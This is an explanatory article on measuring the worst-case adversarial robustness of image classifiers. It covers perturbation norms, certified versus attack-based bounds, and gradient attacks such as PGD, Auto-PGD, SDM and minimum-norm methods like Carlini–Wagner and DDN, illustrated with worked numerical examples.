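# Testing the worst-case adversarial robustness of image classifiers at scale

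## What a worst-case test measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "frog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which turn pixel values into one score per class through many layers of arithmetic. A classifier's adversarial robustness is its ability to still classify a picture correctly after someone deliberately alters it slightly. In a worst-case test, the tester decides in advance which alterations are allowed, then tries to find out, for each test image, whether any of them makes the classifier fail.

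A picture can be written as a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. Let y be the correct class. An adversarial example is an altered picture x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where the change δ comes from a set Δ of permitted changes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *RobustBench* and note that testers typically choose Δ so that every altered picture still shows an object of class y. Without that condition, a changed prediction might be correct.

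The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimiser to find the smallest change to a photograph that would make AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, give a wrong label of their choosing. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet labels every altered photograph "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps an ordinary image file uses to store a colour.

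### Norms, budgets and datasets

The set Δ usually contains every change whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Four norms are commonly used to measure size. The table gives each norm for the change (0.03, −0.04, 0) to an image with three values, along with the reference budgets that *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses for the two main datasets.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.03, −0.04, 0) | Budget on CIFAR-10 | Budget on ImageNet |
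|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of altered values | 2 | none established | none established |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | 12 | 40 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.04 | 8/255 | 4/255 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. ImageNet holds ordinary photographs in a thousand classes. Most results use these two, partly because of the computation required. An attack may need thousands of passes through the network for one picture, which is practical for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but on ImageNet testers often use a sample of 1,000. Another reason is that models trained to resist adversarial changes are already available for both. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 such models on the public leaderboard RobustBench: 118 for CIFAR-10, 30 for ImageNet and 38 for CIFAR-100, a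 related dataset with a hundred classes.

Budgets in different norms are hard to compare. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value in a CIFAR-10 picture change by up to eight colour steps. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But that ℓ2 budget lets a single value change by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A model can therefore do well in one norm and badly in another, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and ε. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to small changes of this kind is necessary but far from sufficient for robustness, since rotations and colour shifts fall outside all four norms.

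### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the worst case can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. Suppose a picture has only two values, a and b, and the classifier labels it "ship" when the score 3a − b − 1 is positive and "frog" when it is negative. The picture (0.6, 0.4) has a score of 1.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.4, so the classifier labels it "ship". The worst case depends on how far this picture is from the nearest one labeled "frog".

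In ℓ∞, the most harmful change of size ε lowers a by ε and raises b by ε. The change in a reduces the score by 3ε and the change in b reduces it by ε, so the score reaches zero at ε = 0.4/4 = 0.1. The picture on the boundary is (0.5, 0.5). In ℓ2, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, and the score falls by √(3² + 1²) = √10 per unit of length along that path. The distance is 0.4/√10 ≈ 0.126, and the boundary picture is (0.48, 0.44). In ℓ1, the best attack changes only a, which has the larger weight, and the distance is 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133.

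In each case the distance is the score divided by a measure of the weights: their absolute sum for ℓ∞, their Euclidean length for ℓ2, and their largest absolute value for ℓ1. This holds as long as the altered values stay between 0 and 1. The same calculation can prove a prediction safe or produce an adversarial example. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the lowest score any change can reach is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the prediction is safe. At a budget of 0.15, the lowest score is −0.2, reached at the adversarial example (0.45, 0.55). With more than two classes, one repeats the calculation for each rival class, using the difference between the leading logit and the rival's, and keeps the smallest distance.

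Adversarial examples do not require a deep network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that people often see them as a flaw of deep networks, although linear classifiers have the same problem. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of 0.062 to reduce one linear classifier to zero accuracy on its training images, and 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. The network was no more robust by this measure, even though its error on unaltered test images was only 1.64%, compared with 7.4% for the linear model.

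### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Adding random noise cannot replace the search, as the linear case shows. Suppose each value of the toy picture moves up or down by 0.11 at random. Only one of the four possible outcomes crosses the boundary. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so there are 2^3072 possible outcomes, and random noise will practically never produce the most harmful one.

A change of length ε straight towards the boundary lowers a linear score by ε times the length of the weight vector. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random change's length lies along any given direction, so random noise has to be roughly √d times longer to lower the score by the same amount. For ImageNet pictures, √d is about 400. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this √d scaling for linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers* and extended it to nonlinear ones whose decision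 boundaries (the surfaces where two classes tie) are flat enough.

They also studied a mixture, in which the attacker searches for the worst change but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor then drops to √(d/m). An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times as long as the true worst case, which may still be invisible on a photograph. On four networks, with subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions, the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), calculated that a linear classifier in 2,500 dimensions was at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to adversarial noise.

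In the MNIST experiments, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Accuracy was still 51% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable to a person.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls training against the worst case overly conservative and proposes "probabilistic robustness", under which a classifier must withstand all but a small proportion of the changes in Δ. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) trains models towards that goal. Its models withstand a larger share of random changes than the baselines do but lose a little accuracy under attack, so the two aims seem to conflict somewhat. The probabilistic figure seems more informative if the disturbance comes from a noisy camera. It is not relevant against an attacker who picks the change, because the attacker needs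 only one that works.

### Why deep networks have no such formula

A typical deep network alternates linear steps with a simple nonlinear one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Within a region of pictures that turn the same ReLUs on and off, the whole network is linear and the calculation above works again. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n such regions, and the nearest mistake may be in any region that the budget reaches.

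*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that even a cleverer method is very unlikely to avoid going through the patterns in general. The paper considers whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. For example, one might ask whether any picture within ε in ℓ∞ has a frog logit at least as high as its ship logit. The paper proves that the general problem is NP-complete by encoding 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, as a network.

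A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of n clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the task is to make at least one of the three true in every clause. In the construction, each variable x becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and its negation becomes 1 − x. A clause over q1, q2 and q3 becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which one ReLU can compute. This equals 1 if any of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The last layer adds up the clauses, and the output condition requires a total of n, so an input that meets it solves the puzzle. The network's inputs can also take values such as 0.5, so Katz and colleagues add a few more ReLUs that force each one close to 0 or 1. A fast method for checking all ReLU networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, which nobody knows how to do.

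Their theorem covers linear conditions in general. For the norm balls used in robustness tests, Croce and colleagues cite results showing that exact robust accuracy is NP-hard to compute even for networks with a single layer. Li, Xie and Li (2020) report in *SoK*, a survey of robustness proofs, that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the true distance.

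These results are about the hardest networks one could construct, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Such a network has up to 2^300 (about 10^90) patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, but the proofs were possible because the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. Image classifiers have far more than 300 ReLUs, however.

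### Two bounds on one number

Call the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every permitted change its true worst-case accuracy. For a deep network of ordinary size nobody can compute this number exactly, so testers close in on it from two sides:

certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right after the strongest attack anyone tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and for which a verifier, a program that looks for proofs, has shown that no permitted change alters the prediction. (Some papers define "robust accuracy" as the true value and then report the attack figure under the same name.)

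Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right. An attack finds adversarial examples for 350 of these, leaving 550, so robust accuracy under this attack is 55%. A verifier proves that 400 of the 550 are safe, so certified accuracy is 40%. Each of the remaining 150 either has an adversarial example that the attack missed or is safe in a way the verifier was too crude to prove. True robust accuracy is therefore between 40% and 55%. A better attack or verifier can only narrow this range, the attack by lowering the upper end and the verifier by raising the lower end.

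When an attack is run on a single image, only success is conclusive. A successful attack produces an altered picture that anyone can check by measuring the change, confirming that the values lie between 0 and 1, and running the classifier once. It doesn't matter how the attacker found the picture. A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing in a space far too large to search completely. The step size may have been wrong, or the search may have stopped too early or got stuck. The attack code may also be at fault. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that public software libraries often contain rewritten versions of attacks that nobody checked against the original code, and that some of them are much weaker.

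Published tests have often overstated worst-case accuracy. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) retested published defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In all but one of 49 cases, the new robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in 8. Because the classifiers had not changed, their true worst-case accuracy had already been at or below the lower figure.

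### What the attacker knows, wants and spends

Most of these tests assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, the rates at which the logits change with each pixel value. Real attackers may know less, but a worst-case figure should not depend on hiding information that could leak. Attacks that use gradients also usually give a tighter upper bound.

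An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong class, like the ostrich above. Testers use targeted attacks even when any mistake would count, because trying each likely wrong class in turn sometimes finds an error that an untargeted attack misses. Attacks can also search either for a mistake within a given ε (fixed-budget attacks) or for the smallest change that causes a mistake (minimum-norm attacks).

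The number of queries measures how much computation an attack uses. One query is one forward pass (computing the logits of one image) or one backward pass (computing a gradient), so an attack that takes 500 steps with one of each uses 1,000 queries per image. If two attacks use different numbers of queries, comparing them mostly favors the one that uses more.

Adversarial training is the most widely studied way to make a classifier pass such tests. During training, the developer attacks the training images and teaches the model to classify the altered copies correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tried a version of this in 2013, mainly to improve ordinary accuracy on MNIST, but their attack was too slow to make it practical. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture, the robust models were on average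 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and budget.

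## Gradient search within a fixed budget

The classifier's decision alone is a poor guide for a fixed-budget attack, because almost every tiny change to the picture leaves it the same. Attackers therefore choose a loss L, a number computed from the logits that tends to rise as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, and try to

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

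The gradient of L with respect to the picture gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step of the search uses two queries.

### From one step to many

The simplest attack takes a single step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the loss as if it were linear around x. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best change to a linear function moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

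x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

For a linear classifier, FGSM gives the exact worst case from the previous section. With the toy score 3a − b − 1 and a budget of 0.11, it changes the picture (0.6, 0.4) to (0.49, 0.51), which has a score of −0.04. In the paper's linear example, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. At the same budget, FGSM also made a deep network, which isn't linear, misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test pictures.

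Training that kind of network on FGSM pictures reduced its error rate under FGSM to 17.9%, but the test used the same attack as the training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that with a large ε, networks trained this way overfit to the narrow set of pictures that FGSM produces and had no robustness against a longer search.

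That longer search was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Here Π is the projection, which replaces a picture with the nearest permitted one. In ℓ∞, it clips each value to within ε of its original and to the range from 0 to 1. In ℓ2, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and shrinks the total change back to length ε if it is longer.

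The table shows PGD on the toy classifier with ε = 0.11 and α = 0.04. The loss is minus the score, so each step lowers a and raises b.

| Step | Before projection | After projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.40 |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.08 |
| 3 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.49, 0.51) | −0.04 |

The third step takes a below its limit of 0.49 and b above its limit of 0.51, so the projection moves both back by 0.01. The result is still an adversarial example, the same one that FGSM found in a single step. On a deep network the gradient changes from step to step, and the extra steps are worth the computation. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and measured 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

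PGD usually begins at a random permitted picture rather than at x itself. Mądry and colleagues explored the loss around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures by running PGD from 100,000 random starts for each. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, so they were different maxima, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss will find much better maxima than PGD does.

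An image can have a high loss and still be classified correctly. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked the average loss over 20 PGD steps on two adversarially trained networks and found that the final values differed by only 0.052. It concludes that average loss does not reliably show which network is more robust.

### Choosing the loss

Mądry and colleagues mostly maximised cross-entropy, the usual training loss. This loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class and p_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j} is the probability of class i, computed from the logits z₁, …, z_K. The loss rises whenever p_y falls.

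An attacker needs some other class to overtake y, but cross-entropy does not depend on how the other classes share the remaining probability. With ten classes, p_y below 10% guarantees a mistake and p_y above 50% guarantees a correct answer, but in between either outcome is possible. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SDM* with two altered copies of one picture. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the runner-up 20.24%, so the attack has failed. In the second, the correct class has 34.74% but a rival has 57.45%, so the attack has succeeded, although the cross-entropy is lower (1.057 against 1.196). They compared PGD with three other attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and estimate that PGD misses 1.5% to 3% of pictures in this way.

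A more serious problem comes from rounding. The gradient of cross-entropy is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

and every term in it shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. Suppose only one rival matters, and its logit is lower than the correct one by a gap g. Then p_y = 1/(1 + e^{−g}). In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^{−g} rounds to 1 once e^{−g} is below 2^{−24}, which happens at g ≈ 16.6. From a gap of about 17, the computer therefore stores p_y as exactly 1, and both the loss and the first term of the gradient as exactly 0. The second term is now tiny but still points towards the rival. It disappears too at a gap somewhere between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware handles the very smallest numbers. After that PGD has no direction to follow.

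A large gap between logits is not evidence of robustness, since a developer can multiply all the logits by 1,000 without changing any prediction. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. A cross-entropy attack reduced this only to 79.67%, while an attack with a different loss reduced it to 41.16%. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

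Something similar had happened with defensive distillation, a training method proposed as a defence. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that distillation stopped existing attacks by making the logits larger. After they shrank the logits again and made two other minor changes, their attack made the network classify 96.4% of MNIST images as a wrong digit of their choice. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) confirmed that the gradients on distilled networks were so small that they rounded to 0 in 32-bit floating point. Replacing the loss was enough to make a failed attack work on these networks.

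One replacement is the logit-difference loss, the largest rival logit minus the correct one:

max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and its gradient doesn't fade as the classifier becomes more confident. It does still grow and shrink with the logits, though, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble here too. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes this dependence by dividing by another difference:

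DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number c multiplies the top and the bottom by c, which cancels. Adding a constant to every logit cancels as well. The table compares the three losses for a picture whose correct class has the first logit.

| Loss | Logits (5, 3, 1) | Logits (50, 30, 10) |
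|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic (about 2 × 10⁻⁹ before rounding) |
| Logit difference | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When the classifier is correct, DLR lies between −1 and 0, reaching 0 when the runner-up ties with the correct class. The denominator makes DLR higher for images where the runner-up is close to the top class and the third class is well behind, which is where the decision is most likely to change.

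### Auto-PGD

PGD also depends heavily on its step size, α. Suppose the loss is highest when some pixel value has risen by 0.03, and α is 0.04. PGD then alternates between raising the value by 0.04 and lowering it back to its original value. Each step depends only on the current image, so once PGD returns to an earlier image, it repeats the same steps for the rest of the run.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) stops the attack at that point. On one ImageNet network, this cut the total steps from 29.1 million to 2.7 million and left robust accuracy unchanged at 58.15%. The reduction was about 96% for some networks but under 2% for two others, on which PGD seldom repeated itself within the 1,000 steps allowed.

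Stopping early saves computation but finds no new adversarial examples. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduces Auto-PGD (APGD), which instead shrinks the step size when progress stalls.

1. The step size η starts at 2ε. In ℓ∞, a step that long carries every value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its permitted range, so the search begins with large jumps.
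2. Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step, z = Π(x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k, y))). From the second iteration on, APGD then adds momentum, by going three quarters of the way to z and adding a quarter of the previous move: x_{k+1} = Π(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1})).
3. At fixed checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve η. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
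4. APGD halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised it. APGD also halves η if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and η did not change there either.
5. After halving η, APGD goes back to the picture with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

The tester only has to choose the number of iterations. With more iterations, the search takes large steps for longer, so the loss rises more slowly at first but ends up higher.

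The paper that introduced APGD compared it with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Every attack had 100 iterations and 5 restarts. APGD gave lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the logit difference and 35 with DLR. This comparison favors PGD, because a tester would have to run all six versions to know which was best. The table gives average robust accuracy over all 43 networks, using the version of PGD that most often did best.

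| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by 4.4 points for PGD and 5.5 for APGD, while switching from PGD to APGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. DLR and the logit difference had similar averages, but on individual networks the logit difference was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, the losses performed almost equally well.

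Most of the networks on which PGD did better had misleading gradients. On these networks, the best version of PGD was usually the one with steps of 2ε, which the paper likens to an informed random search.

Doldo and colleagues report that plain PGD is often stronger than APGD, but their clearest cases are hard to accept. On one well-known CIFAR-10 network, they report 69.35% robust accuracy under APGD, with 500 iterations and 5 restarts, and 62.02% under PGD. The original paper had measured 61.74% under APGD on the same network with 100 iterations and no restarts. A larger budget should not make an attack almost 8 points weaker, so something probably went wrong in the newer APGD runs.

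They also object that a PGD run caught in a cycle wastes its remaining iterations, so the original baseline was weaker than it could have been. This is fair, but the effect seems small. When they restarted PGD from a new random point after each cycle, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 points. Liu and colleagues gave PGD and APGD 500 iterations each on another CIFAR-10 network and found that APGD fooled it on 0.73% of the test pictures that PGD had missed, while the reverse happened on less than 0.03%.

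### Restarts and targeted runs

A restart repeats the attack from a new random starting point. A picture counts as robust only if every run fails on it, so restarts can only lower robust accuracy. The cost grows in proportion to the number of runs, although a tester can save some of it by dropping each picture as soon as one run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues varied both the number of steps and the number of restarts on an adversarially trained MNIST network:

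| Steps per run | Runs | Queries per picture, at most | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 80 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 1,600 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 89.3% |

The first 120 extra queries lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points. The next 3,800 lowered it by another 2.5.

Restarts help when a run happens to end at a poor local maximum, but they help much less when the loss steers nearly every run in the wrong direction. Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds rival A's by 1 and rival B's by 2, and the budget allows an attacker to narrow the gap to A only to 0.5 but to close the gap to B completely. An untargeted attack on the logit difference works on whichever gap is currently smaller. From most starting points that is the gap to A, so the attack narrows it to 0.5 and stalls. A targeted attack on B succeeds because it optimizes only the gap to B.

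For targeted runs, the APGD paper changes the DLR loss to

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

where t is the target class. The new denominator is necessary because t may be in third place while y is in first. The old formula would then equal −1 for every nearby picture, and its gradient would be zero.

Targeted attacks usually aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered picture. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% on ImageNet. The APGD paper compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted restarts, both using the DLR loss. The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet networks. The difference was often 1 to 3 points, but on one network robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. At 100 iterations per run, nine runs use 1,800 queries per picture and five use 1,000, so the comparison somewhat favours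 targeting, but the extra 800 queries seem unlikely to explain a 12-point gap. On MNIST, the untargeted restarts did better on six of nine networks.

On another of the CIFAR-10 networks, APGD nearly matched the result of a variant of PGD with about one-fortieth of the queries. The network's developers had used the PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, about 72,000 queries per image, and reported 52.81% robust accuracy. Nine targeted runs of APGD gave 52.85% with 1,800 queries per image.

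### Recent improvements

Newer work has mostly returned to the loss function. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies the rounding problem in cross-entropy and adds a scaling factor chosen to minimize the relative error in the gradient. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it reports stronger attacks with this factor than with plain cross-entropy, the logit difference or DLR.

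Liu and colleagues change the loss during the attack. Their method, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), first lowers the probability of the correct class. Later stages use a loss that raises the probability of the most likely wrong class relative to the correct class. This loss also lowers the second-largest probability, then the third-largest, and so on, which leaves more probability for the most likely wrong class. Each stage starts from the result of the previous one, and the cycle can repeat.

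The SDM experiments used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, on networks trained for the study with four variants of adversarial training. With 500 iterations per attack, the networks misclassified on average 54.3% of the test images under SDM, 50.1% under APGD and 49.3% under PGD. An attack based on the logit difference reached 52.5%. It would be expected to beat APGD if APGD used cross-entropy here, so part of SDM's 4.2-point lead over APGD probably comes from avoiding cross-entropy. SDM led the logit-difference attack by 1.8 points.

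SDM is most useful when computation is scarce. On the network with standard adversarial training, 10 iterations of SDM caused errors on 56.87% of images, while 500 iterations of PGD caused errors on 56.55%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SDM came within 0.25 points, on average, of AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, with 15% to 20% of the computation.

But SDM needs a suitable split of its iterations into cycles, stages and steps, and Liu and colleagues chose theirs by trial on some of the networks and datasets they then used for the comparison. Its advantage also depends on the perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, SDM beat APGD at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, but APGD was slightly stronger at 16/255 and above.

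## Search for the smallest change that causes an error

A fixed-budget attack gives robust accuracy for one ε. To learn how the classifier does at half that budget, the tester has to run the attack again. A minimum-norm attack avoids the repetition by minimising the size of the change itself:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the classifier getting x + δ wrong and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

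For each picture, the attack returns a distance d, the size of the smallest successful change it found. If the classifier gets the unaltered picture wrong, d is 0.

### From distances to a robustness curve

An attacker can use a change of size d whenever the budget is at least d. A picture therefore counts as robust at ε only if d is greater than ε, and robust accuracy is the share of such pictures:

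ρ(ε) = (number of pictures with d > ε) / (number of pictures)

Plotting ρ(ε) against ε gives the robustness curve. Suppose an attack finds distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07 for five pictures. At ε = 0.03, only the pictures at 0.04 and 0.07 survive, so robust accuracy is 2/5, or 40%. Robust accuracy at any other ε can be calculated from the same five distances, with no further queries.

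| Budget ε | Pictures still classified correctly | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 5 | 100% |
| from 0.01 to just below 0.02 | 4 | 80% |
| from 0.02 to just below 0.04 | 2 | 40% |
| from 0.04 to just below 0.07 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.07 and above | 0 | 0% |

Papers on minimum-norm attacks often report only the median distance, which is the smallest budget at which at least half of the pictures fail. Here the median is 0.02. The mean is 0.032, which equals the area under the curve.

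Each d is only an upper bound on the true smallest distance, so the true accuracy curve can never lie above the measured one. Suppose the picture with d = 0.04 also has an adversarial example at distance 0.025 that the attack missed. Then true accuracy at ε = 0.03 is at most 20%, and the measured curve is too high for every budget from 0.025 up to 0.04.

A high success rate is weak evidence that a minimum-norm attack is good, because almost any attack eventually causes an error if the change can be arbitrarily large. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports results for one such attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with two settings. Both settings fooled the network on every image, but the mean ℓ2 distance was 1.58 with 100 steps and 0.47 with up to 90,000 steps.

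### Penalties and multipliers

The search for the smallest change requires the classifier's output to be wrong, and no simple formula gives the nearest misclassified image. A fixed-budget attack constrains only the change δ, and a projection enforces that constraint with little computation. The main smallest-change attacks differ in how they handle the lack of a simple formula.

| Attack | How it handles the constraint | Norms |
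|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | adds a penalty with a fixed weight, then tries other weights | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| PDPGD | adjusts the weight during the search | all four |
| PDGD | adjusts the weight during the search | ℓ2 |
| ALMA | adjusts the weight and adds a steeper penalty | ℓ1, ℓ2 |
| DDN | adjusts a radius during the search | ℓ2 |
| FMN | adjusts a radius that it first estimates | all four |
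| APGD-min | adjusts a radius, with APGD's step rule | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| FAB | projects onto a flat approximation of the boundary | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| σ-zero | replaces the count of changed values with a smooth function | ℓ0 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In its untargeted ℓ2 form, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, 0)

where c is a positive constant. The second term is the correct class's lead over its closest rival, and it becomes zero once the classifier is wrong.

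The toy classifier shows what c does. Its score at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.4, and moving a distance t straight towards the boundary lowers it to 0.4 − √10·t. Up to the boundary, the attack minimises t² + c(0.4 − √10·t), which is smallest at t = c√10/2. With c = 0.04, the attack stops at t = 0.063, halfway to the boundary, and fails. With c = 0.08, it reaches the boundary at t = 0.126, the correct distance. Any larger c gives the same answer, because going further would increase t² without lowering the penalty.

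On a deep network, a large c makes the first steps follow whichever direction reduces the lead fastest, mostly regardless of distance, so the search can end at an unnecessarily distant mistake. The attack therefore repeats the whole optimisation with different values of c, using a binary search to find the smallest one that works. On MNIST, the distance found with this c was within 5% of the distance found with the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Rony and colleagues found that the best c for different MNIST pictures ranged from 2^−11 to 2^5, so no single value suits them all.

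A fixed c also requires a loss whose gradient stays at a similar scale throughout the search. Losses based on the target class's probability have tiny gradients near the original picture and much larger ones near the boundary, so a c large enough to start the search is far too large later. With one such loss, the average c was about a million and the attack succeeded in only 55% of runs with randomly chosen target classes, compared with 100% when the loss was the logit difference.

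The attack keeps pixel values valid by writing each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every real w. The optimiser can then search over w without clipping pixel values. Rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file can undo a very small change. If rounding weakens the result, the attack adjusts one pixel value at a time to restore it.

Primal-dual methods avoid the repeated runs by treating the weight as a second unknown, the multiplier λ. Each iteration changes the picture to reduce ‖δ‖ plus λ times the correct class's lead, then raises λ if the classifier is still right and lowers it if the classifier is wrong. On the toy classifier, with the squared ℓ2 norm and small enough steps, λ settles at 0.08, the value that the Carlini–Wagner attack would have to find by trial.

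Primal-Dual Gradient Descent (PDGD) searches for the smallest change δ that causes an error, using ordinary gradient steps in ℓ2. The other norms have kinks or jumps where a gradient is unhelpful, so Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent (PDPGD) handles the norm with a separate "proximal" step. In ℓ1, for example, this step moves every entry of δ towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero.

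ALMA, an augmented-Lagrangian attack, also updates a multiplier λ, but adds a penalty that grows faster than linearly with the correct class's lead. The penalty pushes harder on pictures far from the boundary and tends to dampen the swings that can occur when δ and λ are each updated in response to the other.

### Growing and shrinking a radius

Rony and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), keeps the change at a chosen ℓ2 length, the radius, and moves the radius up and down:

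1. Take a step of length α along the cross-entropy gradient, whatever the gradient's own length.
2. If the previous picture fooled the classifier, shrink the radius by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the whole change to the new radius, then clip the picture to valid values.

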